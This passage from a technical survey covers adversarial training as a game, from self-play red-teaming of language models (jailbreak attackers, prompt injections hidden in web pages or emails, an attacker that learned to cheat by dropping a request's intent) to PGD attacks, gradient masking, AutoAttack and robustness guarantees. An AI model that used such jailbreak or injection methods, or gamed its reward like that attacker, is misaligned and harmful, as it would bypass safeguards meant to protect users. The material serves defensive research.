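The game also penalizes both players for straying from their starting behaviour. Juneja and colleagues argue that this makes each payoff strongly concave in the player's own strategy, so optimistic steps converge quickly to a unique equilibrium. But strong concavity of this kind doesn't guarantee convergence in a game that isn't zero-sum. If each player receives 2xy minus half the square of its own choice, both payoffs are strongly concave in the player's own choice, yet from x = y = 1 each player keeps raising its choice without limit. The penalty has to outweigh the players' influence on each other, as in Rosen's theorem. Juneja and colleagues say that their theorem concerns idealized strategies and that training the networks may not find the equilibrium.

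### Language models on both sides

Developers of language models often look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give harmful answers it should refuse. They usually train an attacker against a fixed model, fine-tune the model on the successful attacks, and repeat (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*). This procedure is closer than image-classifier training to the complete refitting that caused cycles in the linear game. Several groups have therefore trained the attacker and the model at the same time with reinforcement learning, a method that makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

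In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let one model play both roles. As attacker, it rewrites a request to disguise it, and as defender, it answers the rewritten request. A separate model judges whether the answer is harmful. Some of the requests are harmless, and the defender loses points for refusing those, since it could otherwise win by refusing everything. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) adds harmless requests for the same reason.

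Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's answer to every prompt is safe according to the judge. The proof assumes that a refusal always scores zero, so the defender can guarantee an average score of at least zero by always refusing. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would send only that prompt and push the average below zero, which contradicts the guarantee. The theorem depends on the judge being right and on the attacker being able to find any such prompt. It gives no reason to expect that training reaches the equilibrium.

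In their experiments, an attacker trained against a fixed defender ended up using a single tactic, out of 35 known ones, in 86.3% of its attacks. It also learned to cheat, and by the end only about 60% of its rewrites kept the intent of the original request. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. But when the self-play attacker didn't reason privately before each move, its attacks were the least diverse of all.

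The defender also improved. On a set of disguised harmful requests, the original 14-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 74.2% of the time. Training on a fixed collection of attacks reduced this to 50.5%, and self-play reduced it to 37.2%. Both methods also included training on ordinary conversation. On another set of jailbreaks, the two methods were nearly equal (10.4% and 10.6%). The defender trained on fixed attacks soon became almost perfect against them, so its training score didn't reflect its weakness on the disguised requests.

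Paulus and colleagues used separate models for the attacker and defender and dropped the zero-sum payoff. In a zero-sum game, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which teaches the defender little about safety. Their attacker scores when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. They argue that the best answer to a prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it, so the game has a unique equilibrium and the defender has nothing to cycle between. This argument fails if the attacker can turn a harmful and a harmless request into the same text. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt, so its best answer then depends on which request is more common, as it did when two inputs with different labels could become the same input. A network also can't adjust its answer to each prompt separately, so learning to resist a new attack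 can undo its resistance to an old one.

Their system produces its training examples with a running average of each model's weights instead of the latest weights. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against a 7-billion-parameter model on three public collections of jailbreaks.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
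| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| No running average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Removing weight averaging did far more damage than removing the attacker's training. Paulus and colleagues suggest that without averaging, each model overfits to the other's most recent changes, as happens in the linear game when the defender refits to the latest attack. No theorem justifies averaging the weights of such networks.

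### Do attackers run out of ideas?

Training a defender alongside the attacker doesn't always keep the attacker varied. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained the two together in three runs and measured how much the attacker's eight attempts at the same task differed. In two runs diversity rose at first, once to 1.66 times that of the untrained attacker, but after 24 attacker updates it had fallen to between 0.61 and 0.63 of the original level in all three. Meanwhile, the attacker's success rate against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. Tava decided to stop after seeing diversity fall, so the reported margins of error are somewhat too narrow.

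This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues. They compared self-play with training against a fixed defender, while Tava compared the trained attacker with the untrained one, so co-training may slow the loss of diversity without preventing it. Tava's attacker also earned rewards only for success, not for variety. In *AdvEvo-MARL*, a 2025 system that trains attackers against groups of cooperating models, diversity fluctuated early on and then rose steadily.

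A narrow attacker can also become weaker. *DACE* (Yu, Wen et al., 2026) tested attackers from MAGIC, an earlier system that trains both sides together, on four models not used in the training. The attacker succeeded 33.5% of the time before training, 43.9% after 150 steps and only 14.3% after 300. Its success against MAGIC's own defender also fell, from 7.7% to 3.8%, so it hadn't simply specialized in beating that defender. A defender that keeps training against such an attacker learns very little.

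OpenAI met the same problem at a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to write prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in web pages, emails or files that a model reads while working for a user. With a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders that resisted different attacks, it learned to look for each one's weaknesses. Many of the attacks it found against one of nine fixed defenders failed against the other eight.

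Wallace and colleagues also checked for cycling, and found that later versions of the attacker were better against almost every version of the defender. If the two had only been going around in a circle, later attackers would have done badly against some earlier defenders. The attacker's success rate rose and fell during training because the defender kept learning to block its current strategy, and the attacker then moved on to more elaborate ones. Defenders that trained against this attacker also became more robust than those that faced a fixed language model, even one that could test its attacks on the defender first. The paper describes most of these patterns in graphs and general terms, so it's hard to say how large the effects were.

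### Keeping past opponents

Fictitious play suggests that the defender should keep training on old attacks. Juneja and colleagues do this with errors from earlier versions of their generator. In GPT-Red's final training run, the attacker instead faced past defenders, which were a collection of earlier OpenAI models.

DACE has the most elaborate version. It stores every successful attack with a count s of successes and f of failures, and estimates the attack's chance of success as

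$$\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}.$$

A new attack starts with s = 1 and f = 0, for an estimate of 2/3. In each round the program multiplies all counts by 0.9, so old evidence counts for less and the estimate drifts back toward 1/2. It then draws a random value for each attack from a distribution around its estimate, which is wider when there is less evidence, and replays the attacks with the highest values. As a result, it replays dangerous attacks often and uncertain ones occasionally. The attacker earns a separate bonus for using combinations of topic and style that are rare in the collection.

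The resulting attacker's success rate on the four unseen models kept rising, from 63.5% at step 150 to 67.7% at step 300. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the strongest automated attack in Yu and colleagues' tests succeeded 42.8% of the time, compared with 54.7% against MAGIC's defender. They also played attackers and defenders from different stages against each other. Defenders became steadily harder to fool, and attacks from earlier rounds succeeded no more than 1.88% of the time against any of them.

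That is good evidence against cycling in this system, but weaker evidence that the pool of past attacks helps. The comparison with MAGIC changes the pool and the diversity bonus together, so the improvement could come from either. Success rates in the matches between stages were also very low throughout, so any forgetting would be hard to detect.

Their formal measure of forgetting can also miss cases of it. It takes the attacks that worked at some earlier time and measures how much their success rate has risen since then. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time, the defender learns to block it, and later it succeeds 90% of the time again. The defender has forgotten everything it learned, but the measure is zero. Comparing the current success rate with the lowest rate reached in between would detect this.

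The pool can lose the same attack, because the program deletes an attack once its estimate falls below 0.45 and its counts add up to more than 2. If each replay counts as one trial, two refusals in successive rounds are enough to delete a new attack. If the defender later becomes vulnerable to it again, the pool can no longer replay it, and the attacker has to rediscover it.

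## Does robustness to projected-gradient attacks imply robustness to every allowed attack?

PGD searches for harmful alterations only by following the gradient of the loss uphill, so a network that withstands it may still fail on allowed alterations that PGD never reaches. How often this happens depends on the defense. When stronger attacks replace PGD, networks from standard adversarial training usually lose a few percentage points of accuracy under attack, while many other defenses have lost most or all of their accuracy.

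### The conjecture and the restarts

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss will find alterations that raise the loss much more than PGD's do. If they are right, a network that withstands PGD withstands every attack of that kind. They compared this to cryptography, which protects against attackers with limited computing time but not against every conceivable attacker.

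Their main evidence was the restart experiment described earlier, in which 100,000 runs of PGD around an image ended at maxima that were far apart but had almost the same loss, with no outliers. The loss also levelled off after a few steps, and networks trained against PGD resisted a range of other attacks.

The restarts show what PGD usually finds. If PGD would reach a much worse alteration from a share p of the starting points, N independent restarts would all miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$. If 100,000 restarts find no outlier, p is probably below 0.00003, but it may not be zero. In high dimensions, a region almost as wide as the threat set can fill a tiny share of its volume. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, a box 99% as wide as the threat set in each value fills only $0.99^{3072}$ of the volume, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. If only starting points in that box led to the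 worst alteration, 100,000 restarts would almost certainly miss it.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher losses might exist, but argued that gradient methods would struggle to find them. This argument is reasonable for attackers who follow the gradient of the same loss, but it doesn't cover attackers who use a different loss or no gradients at all.

### Four ways for PGD to fail

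The first is gradient masking, in which damaging alterations exist but the gradients don't lead toward them. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth of its range before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, get around this by running the network with the rounding in place but computing the gradient as if the rounding did nothing. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough for the attack to follow. Randomness in the defense can also hide the gradient, as can very long chains of computation, in which gradients shrink toward zero or grow extremely large.

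They list several symptoms of masking:

- a one-step attack does better than one with many steps;
- an attack without gradients does better than one with them;
- random sampling finds errors where PGD finds none;
- some images survive even when the attacker has an unlimited budget.

A properly working attack with no limit on how much it can change an image will always succeed, because it can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

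PGD can miss the highest loss because of its step size, even when the gradients are good. Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel is 3 units above its original value, and PGD takes steps of 2 units from the original. The pixel moves to 2, then 4, then back to 2, without ever reaching 3. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that no single step size suits every network. One defense kept 13.8% accuracy when PGD took steps of a quarter of the budget and 4.4% when it took steps of twice the budget. For another defense, the larger steps made the attack weaker, leaving 9.7% accuracy compared with 1.9% for the smaller steps. Their Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the budget. At intervals, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps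 raised the loss or if the best loss has stalled.

The loss can also saturate. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient should do no harm, but a computer rounds very small numbers to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic it rounds $e^{-110}$ to zero, so if the true label's score is ahead by 110, the computed cross-entropy has no slope at all. On one very confident CIFAR-10 network, PGD left 78.9% accuracy. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD far more effective, as it did for the attacks on the overconfident text classifier described earlier. Croce and Hein propose a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores:

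$$-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the true label's score, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. With a true-label score of 50 and wrong-label scores of 30 and 10, the loss is −20/40 = −0.5, and multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change it. The loss is positive only when the network is wrong.

Finally, projected-gradient attacks can miss rare maxima of the loss even with restarts. Adding restarts helps little in high dimensions, so Croce and Hein use attacks that search in different ways.

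### What stronger attacks found

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks cut accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven, and to 55% for the other. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network was one of the two that didn't rely on masked gradients, and its accuracy stayed at 47%.

Researchers responded by testing their defenses against adaptive attacks, and by 2020 nearly every new defense came with such a test, but the tests were often inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defenses from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, mostly with simpler attacks than the original papers had used. Many of the original attacks maximized a loss that didn't reliably track whether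 the attack succeeded, so they could fail even with a perfect optimizer. Several papers also combined a new defense with adversarial training, and the combination was often less robust than adversarial training alone because the attack used in training was too weak.

AutoAttack, the standard test mentioned earlier, is Croce and Hein's attempt to make good evaluation automatic. It runs four attacks:

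- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy;
- Auto-PGD on a version of the scale-free loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn;
- an attack that looks for the smallest alteration that crosses the decision boundary;
- a random search that uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust to AutoAttack only if all four of its attacks fail. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

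Much of that difference comes from the original papers' weak attacks, so a comparison with a well-run PGD attack is more informative. The PGD attack in the table uses momentum, 100 steps and five restarts. All the networks are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255, and the figures are percent accuracies.

| Defense | PGD | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard adversarial training and close variants** | | | |
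| Mądry and colleagues' network | 44.8 | 44.0 | 0.8 |
| Fast one-step training | 45.9 | 43.2 | 2.7 |
| TRADES | 55.2 | 53.1 | 2.1 |
| PGD training, stopped early | 56.8 | 53.4 | 3.4 |
| Training with extra unlabelled images | 61.8 | 59.5 | 2.3 |
| **Other defenses, some combined with adversarial training** | | | |
| k-winners-take-all | 36.0 | 18.5 | 17.5 |
| Feature scattering | 66.5 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
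| Level-set control | 78.9 | 40.2 | 38.7 |
| Bilateral training | 69.1 | 26.9 | 42.1 |
| Replacement for cross-entropy | 85.7 | 0.0 | 85.7 |

TRADES penalizes the network when an attack changes its output, whether or not the output was right. A k-winners-take-all network keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its output jumps when the image changes slightly. Feature scattering and bilateral training change the attack used in training. Level-set control is meant to push the decision boundary away from the data.

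Three more networks in Croce and Hein's collection belong in the first group, and across all eight the drop ranges from 0.8 to 3.4 points, averaging 2.4. Ranking the defenses by PGD alone would have nearly reversed their order. Four of the five networks in the second group do better under PGD than every network in the first, but under AutoAttack all five do worse than the network trained with extra images.

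The results partly support the conjecture. On the early-stopped network, accuracy was 56.76% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 56.78% under PGD, so PGD seems to find nearly the highest cross-entropy that gradient methods can reach. But accuracy fell to 53.43% when Auto-PGD targeted one wrong label at a time with the scale-free loss. This attack also uses only gradients, and it succeeded because it maximized a different loss.

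Random search can also beat gradient-based attacks. On Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, the two Auto-PGD attacks in AutoAttack each reduced accuracy to 90.57%, while random search reduced it to 88.56%. Random search was the strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks, or tied for strongest, on all nine digit networks. Athalye and colleagues list random search outperforming gradient-based attacks as a symptom of gradient masking, although the symptom is mild here.

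AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. When Croce and Hein ran the random search for longer on the k-winners-take-all network, with ten restarts, accuracy on a sample of 500 images fell to 8.0%, compared with 18.5% under AutoAttack. Tramèr and colleagues think that no automatic attack can replace one designed for the particular defense. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, which is consistent with this view.

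AutoAttack is still the usual test, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable evaluation. The best accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 has risen substantially since these early models. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, list a 2023 network with 70.69%. The most robust model in *VanillaBench*, which covers the public RobustBench ranking as it stood in 2026, has 75.28%, with 93.6% on unaltered images. That comparison includes no CIFAR-10 models from after 2024, so it shows no progress in 2025 or 2026, though unlisted models may do better. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts adversarial training among the few defenses that survive adaptive attacks, but notes that it scales poorly to large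 models and doesn't protect against other kinds of alteration.

### Comparing PGD with the exact answer

Stronger attacks find successful alterations that PGD missed, but they don't show how many remain. For small networks, a verifier can describe the network and the threat set as a system of constraints, then either find an allowed alteration that fools the network or prove that none exists.

The hard part is the ReLU activation, $v=\max(0,u)$. If u can range from a negative number l to a positive number h, a verifier can write it with one extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1:

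$$v\ge 0,\qquad v\ge u,\qquad v\le h\,a,\qquad v\le u-l(1-a).$$

With a = 1 these constraints force v = u, and with a = 0 they force v = 0. Everything else in the network is linear, so the question becomes a mixed-integer linear program. Each ReLU that could be either on or off within the budget doubles the number of on-off combinations, so verification is practical only for small networks or small budgets. This is consistent with the NP-completeness result of Katz and colleagues mentioned earlier.

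*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes how Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used Katz's verifier, Reluplex, to grade attacks. They repeatedly shrink the budget until the verifier proves that no change within it fools the network. Suppose an attack needs a change of 0.12 to fool a network on an image, but the verifier finds a successful change within 0.09 and proves that there is none within 0.08. With a budget of 0.10, the attack would fail, and anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that the network was safe on that image.

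*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) applied this to ten handwritten digits, using two networks, one of them trained with PGD. For each digit, the search targeted each of the nine wrong labels under two measures of distance. Some searches ran out of time, but among those that finished, adversarial training increased the smallest successful alteration by a factor of about 4.2. This was early evidence that PGD training does more than hide errors from PGD, though ten digits are a very small sample.

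In 2019, Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake used mixed-integer programs to make verification fast enough for a whole test set. They computed the exact robust accuracy of a digit classifier when an attacker could change each pixel by up to a tenth of its range. They found changes that fooled the classifier on 4.38% of the images and proved that no allowed change could fool it on the rest. On all the networks they tested, their verifier found more successful alterations than a strong gradient attack did.

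Croce and Hein's digit results include a network trained to be easy to verify. Its accuracy is 94.98% under PGD and 93.96% under AutoAttack, and a verifier guarantees at least 93.32% under any allowed attack. Of the 10,000 test images, PGD therefore missed between 102 and 166 that an attacker could exploit. These make up between 23% and 33% of the correctly classified images on which an attack can succeed.

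Newer verifiers split the problem into cases and bound each one on graphics processors. They handle larger networks, but they still leave some images undecided on many PGD-trained networks. No verifier has computed the exact robust accuracy of the large CIFAR-10 networks in the table above.

### Attacking the margin

Auto-PGD found more errors after it stopped maximizing cross-entropy, which fits the earlier warning that the alteration with the highest cross-entropy may not cause an error. Robey and colleagues build a theory of adversarial training on this mismatch. Let $f_j$ be the network's score for label j. They let the attacker solve

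$$\max_{j\neq y}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\big[f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)\big].$$

The best δ fools the network if the maximum is positive, but no allowed alteration does if the maximum is negative. The attacker solves one smooth problem for each wrong label and keeps the best result.

They give an example with two features and three labels, in which the scores are

$$f_1=-x_2,\qquad f_2=-x_1,\qquad f_3=x_1.$$

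The input is (0, −1), its true label is 1, and the attacker can move it a Euclidean distance of 0.8. The original scores are (1, 0, 0).

| Attack | Altered input | Scores | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cross-entropy | (0, −0.2) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.97 | 1, correct |
| Highest margin for label 3 | (0.57, −0.43) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.92 | 3, wrong |

The first attack uses its whole budget to lower the true label's score, which leaves the two wrong labels tied just below it. The second lowers the true label's score by less and uses the rest of its budget to raise one wrong label above it. Better optimization would not help the first attack, because it already reaches the exact maximum of the cross-entropy. The first attack fails and the second succeeds for every budget between about 0.71, where an error first becomes possible, and 1.

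Robey and colleagues call this a non-zero-sum game, because the attacker maximizes the margin of a wrong label while the defender still minimizes cross-entropy. The players' underlying goals remain opposed, but they optimize different smooth substitutes for the error. The defender needs a substitute that is never below the error, so that minimizing it limits the error, while the attacker needs one that is high only when there is an error.

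Their further claim, that the usual training objective "voids all guarantees" about robustness, is too strong. When a classifier gets an input wrong, it gives the true label a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least log 2, about 0.69. If the highest cross-entropy in the threat set is below that, no allowed alteration can cause an error. In the example it is 0.97, so this bound can't show whether an error is possible. When an attack that maximizes cross-entropy fails to cause an error, the defender can't conclude that every other allowed attack would fail too.

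The resulting attack, called BETA, was tested on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models of the time. With 30 steps and no restarts, its accuracy estimates differed from AutoAttack's by 0.03 to 0.17 points, and it ran about five times as fast on average. Croce and Hein's earlier Auto-PGD attack, aimed at one wrong label at a time and also run for 30 steps, did slightly better on eight of the nine models and equally well on the other. The theory therefore does more to explain why that earlier attack works than to improve on it.

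The choice of attack also affects training. The table compares networks trained with ten-step PGD to those trained with ten-step BETA, and gives accuracy in percent for the best and last checkpoints.

| Test attack | PGD training, best | PGD training, last | BETA training, best | BETA training, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 40 steps | 45.91 | 39.45 | 45.22 | 45.00 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 43.64 | 40.21 | 44.54 | 44.36 |
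| Auto-PGD | 44.36 | 42.62 | 44.32 | 44.12 |

The two methods are about equal at their best checkpoints. If training continues, PGD training gets worse, which is the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues found, but BETA training hardly does. Robey and colleagues conclude that overfitting comes from the wrong choice of loss for the attacker. That may be right, but BETA also does far more computation per update, because it runs a separate attack for each of the nine wrong labels, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The amount of overfitting is also uncertain, since it is 6.5 points when measured with PGD and only 1.7 with Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD should be the stronger attack, yet it found fewer errors than PGD in the last PGD-trained checkpoint, so at least that Auto-PGD result should be checked.

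### When does minimizing the surrogate minimize the errors?

Suppose the defender could always find the worst allowed attack, and so could minimize the true worst-case surrogate loss. If the problem were easy enough, both the loss and the errors would approach zero. But when the attacker can make inputs with different labels identical, the lowest possible loss is above zero, and a model can come close to it while making many more errors than necessary.

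This happened in the earlier example, where the attacker can turn either of two inputs into the other. A network with outputs of 0.001 and −0.001 had almost the lowest logistic loss but twice the error rate of a constant answer.

Theorists call a loss adversarially consistent if this can't happen, meaning that whenever a sequence of models approaches the lowest worst-case loss, it also approaches the lowest adversarial error. Write φ(m) for the loss at margin m. For two classes, Frank and Niles-Weed proved in 2023 that φ is consistent for all data exactly when some margin m satisfies

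$$\tfrac12\big[\varphi(m)+\varphi(-m)\big]<\varphi(0).$$

When both labels are equally likely, some nonzero score m must give a lower expected loss than a score of 0. No convex loss meets this condition, because the average of a convex function at m and −m is never below its value at 0. This rules out the logistic, hinge and exponential losses.

A ramp loss does pass. It is 1 for negative margins, falls in a straight line to 0 at a margin of 1, and stays there. At m = 1 the average is 1/2, while φ(0) = 1. In the two-input example, the network with outputs of ±0.001 now has a worst-case loss of 1 and a constant output of 1 has a loss of 1/2, so minimizing the worst-case loss would favor the better classifier. The drawback is that the ramp is flat wherever the network is wrong, so the gradient there is zero and gradient descent can't use it to correct the errors.

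Convex losses can still be consistent for many data distributions. If the data have densities, a convex loss that is consistent without an attacker is also consistent with one exactly when the optimal robust classifier is unique in the sense described earlier. This uniqueness requires an optimal attack that leaves almost no inputs at points where the labels are equally likely. The two-input example doesn't meet this condition because its optimal attack moves equal amounts of both labels to the same point.

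Consistency concerns only the limit. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, bounded the extra errors that a given amount of extra loss allows. In the simplest case, some classifier makes no errors under attack, for example because the classes are more than 2ε apart. Any classifier's adversarial error is then at most its worst-case loss divided by φ(0). For the logistic loss, φ(0) is log 2, so a worst-case loss of 0.01 allows an error rate of at most about 1.4%. This bound follows from averaging the earlier log 2 argument over the data.

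When some errors are unavoidable, the bound depends on how clear the labels remain after an optimal attack. Suppose the probability of +1 at every attacked point is at least α away from 1/2. Then

$$\text{excess error}\;\le\;\frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{excess loss}}{\varphi(0)-C(\tfrac12-\alpha)},$$

where C(η) is the lowest average loss at a point where the label is +1 with probability η. With the logistic loss and α = 1/4, the factor in front of the excess loss is about 20, so an excess loss of 0.001 allows at most 2 percentage points of extra error. As α shrinks to zero the factor for a convex loss grows without limit. For the ramp loss it stays at about 5 even when α is zero, and an earlier theorem lowers it to 1.

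The condition applies to the attacked data, and Frank notes that clear labels in the original data don't guarantee it. A third bound drops the condition and needs only the uniqueness of the optimal classifier, but it depends on how much of the attacked data lies near the point where both labels are equally likely. For two equally common, normally distributed classes with standard deviation 1 and centres 1.4 apart, Frank shows that the share of attacked inputs whose label probability is within z of 1/2 is at most 16z for a budget of 0.2 and 160z for a budget of 0.65. At 0.7 the attacker can bring the two centres together, so the optimal classifier is no longer unique and the bound fails.

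These theorems concern two classes and the exact worst-case loss. To use the last two bounds, a defender would also need to know the lowest loss any classifier could reach, which nobody knows for real images.

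## What must an imperfect attack satisfy for training against it to give a guarantee?

Frank's bounds guarantee a low error rate when the worst-case loss is low. But a defender who trains against PGD sees only the loss that PGD finds, which may be well below the worst case. Training against such an attack still gives a guarantee if the gap between the two losses is bounded.

### Counting the misses

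Write R(θ) for a model's adversarial risk and $R_A(\theta)$ for its average loss on inputs altered by an attack A. The attack stays within the threat set, so $R_A(\theta)\le R(\theta)$ for every model. If the attack's loss on the final model $\hat\theta$ falls short of the worst loss by at most a on average, then

$$R(\hat\theta)\le R_A(\hat\theta)+a .$$

When the loss counts errors, it can be more natural to limit the share of failures that the attack misses. Suppose the attack finds at least 80% of the inputs on which some allowed alteration causes an error. A measured error of 40% then means an adversarial risk of at most 40%/0.8 = 50%. A sensible attack tries each unaltered input first, so it catches every error that occurs without alteration. If such errors make up 10 of the 40 percentage points and the attack finds at least 80% of the other failures, the bound improves slightly, to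 10% + 30%/0.8 = 47.5%.

The same reasoning shows how close the trained model is to the best one. Suppose training brings $R_A$ to within b of its lowest value. That lowest value can't exceed the lowest adversarial risk, because $R_A$ never exceeds R, so

$$R(\hat\theta)\le \min_\theta R(\theta)+a+b .$$

The attack needs to be accurate only on the final model. Everywhere else it just has to stay within the threat set.

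An attack that is accurate on one model may still give no guarantee, because training picks the final model for its low measured loss and so favours models on which the attack is weak. Suppose one model has an adversarial risk of 30% and the attack measures 28%, while another has a risk of 90% and the attack measures 5%. Training picks the second model, but a check on the first alone would have shown the attack to be off by only two percentage points. Adversarial training with a one-step attack collapses in this way.

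The limit on misses must also hold on fresh data, because training can make a network's weak points harder for the attack to find around the training images than elsewhere. If the attack causes errors on 40% of 10,000 new images, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that it causes errors on less than 41.2% of the population. If it also finds 80% of the failures in the population, the adversarial risk is then below 51.5%.

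Nobody knows the value of *a* for PGD on a large network. On the small digit-classification network that a verifier could check, PGD succeeded on only 67% to 77% of the correctly classified images that an attacker could exploit.

### An attack that may overshoot the budget

For some classifiers, there is an efficient attack with a proven limit on which adversarial examples it can miss. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) studies polynomial threshold functions, which output the sign of a polynomial in the features. Its attack may use alterations of size up to γδ, and it does at least as well as the best alteration of size δ, so if it fails, no alteration of size δ can succeed.

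For linear classifiers γ is 1, because the worst attack has an exact formula. For quadratic classifiers, finding the worst attack is NP-hard, so the algorithm solves an easier problem. It replaces the change to each feature with a vector of length at most δ, and each product of two changes with the inner product of their vectors. A semidefinite program can maximize the result exactly, and its maximum is at least as high as the true one. The algorithm then projects the vectors onto a random direction to get an ordinary alteration. With constant probability, a single random projection matches the semidefinite program's value, and the largest of the n changes is of order $\delta\sqrt{\log n}$. So γ grows like $\sqrt{\log n}$, which is about 2.6 for 784 pixels, up to a constant factor.

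The learner searches for polynomial coefficients that fit the training data, and uses the attack to rule candidates out. It runs the attack with a target size of δ/γ. If the attack succeeds, it has found a real alteration of size at most δ, so the learner discards the candidate and any others that fail on the same alteration. A classifier that is robust at δ is never discarded. When the attack fails on all the training inputs, the current candidate is robust on them at δ/γ. For example, with γ = 3 and δ = 0.3, the learner finds a quadratic classifier that is robust at 0.1 if some quadratic classifier makes no errors at 0.3.

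Awasthi and colleagues put the number of examples needed for a robust test error of ε at about Δ/ε², where Δ is the VC dimension. A quadratic in 784 pixels has 308,505 coefficients, so ε = 0.1 requires about 31 million examples, ignoring constant factors. This may be too low, because their argument treats the squares and products as extra features of a linear classifier, then applies a result that assumes the same perturbations are possible at every input. Changing x by 0.1 changes x² much more when x is large, so the features don't meet that assumption. Other methods of proof still give a polynomial number of examples, though possibly a larger one.

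An efficient learner must lose some radius. Awasthi and colleagues prove that with γ = 1, learning a robust quadratic classifier is computationally hard, even when a perfectly robust one exists and the learner may fail on almost a quarter of the inputs.

### When the learner is imperfect too

Training a network is itself only approximate. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, assume a learner that, for any weighting of m possible losses, finds a model whose weighted loss is at most α times the lowest possible. In each of T rounds, the attacker shifts weight toward the losses that have been highest so far, and the learner trains a new model against the new weights. If τ is the lowest worst-case loss of any single model, and losses lie between 0 and 1, an even mixture of the T models has a worst-case expected loss of at most

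$$\alpha\tau+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{T}} .$$

The ατ term bounds the learner's weighted loss in every round, because for any weights some model has a weighted loss of at most τ. The square-root term bounds the attacker's regret. With α = 1.2, τ = 0.1 and four losses, the full bound is 0.36 after 50 rounds and 0.14 after 5,000.

If the list leaves out some attacks, and the strongest of these raises the final mixture's loss by at most a above the loss from the strongest attack on the list, the bound grows by a. The bound therefore multiplies the optimum by the learner's error and adds the attacker's errors. The attack's error was also added in Meunier and colleagues' algorithm, where the models were fixed and the attack was approximate.

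Chen and colleagues show that finding a single model this good is NP-hard in general, even with a perfect learner. For losses that are convex in the prediction, such as cross-entropy, averaging the models' predicted probabilities avoids this difficulty. On handwritten digits with four kinds of corruption, averaging 50 networks gave worst-case losses of 0.19 to 0.34 on four sets of corruptions, compared with 1.25 to 1.31 for drawing one of the networks at random.

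### From the training set to new inputs

Chen and colleagues' attacker chooses one corruption for the whole data set. An attacker who can choose separately among k alterations of each of n inputs has $k^n$ options, too many to list. Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015), in *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*, had already handled this case by keeping separate weights for each input's altered versions. After every round, their algorithm raises the weight of each altered version that the current classifier got wrong. The learner then finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error, and they assume it can do this exactly.

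They prove that $4n\ln k/\varepsilon^2$ rounds bring the mixture within ε of the best possible on the training set. With n = 1,000 inputs, k = 100 alterations of each, and ε = 0.05, this comes to 7.4 million rounds. The factor n seems unnecessary. Each input has its own weights, so the usual regret bound applies to each input and therefore to their average. Without the factor n, 7,400 rounds are enough in this example.

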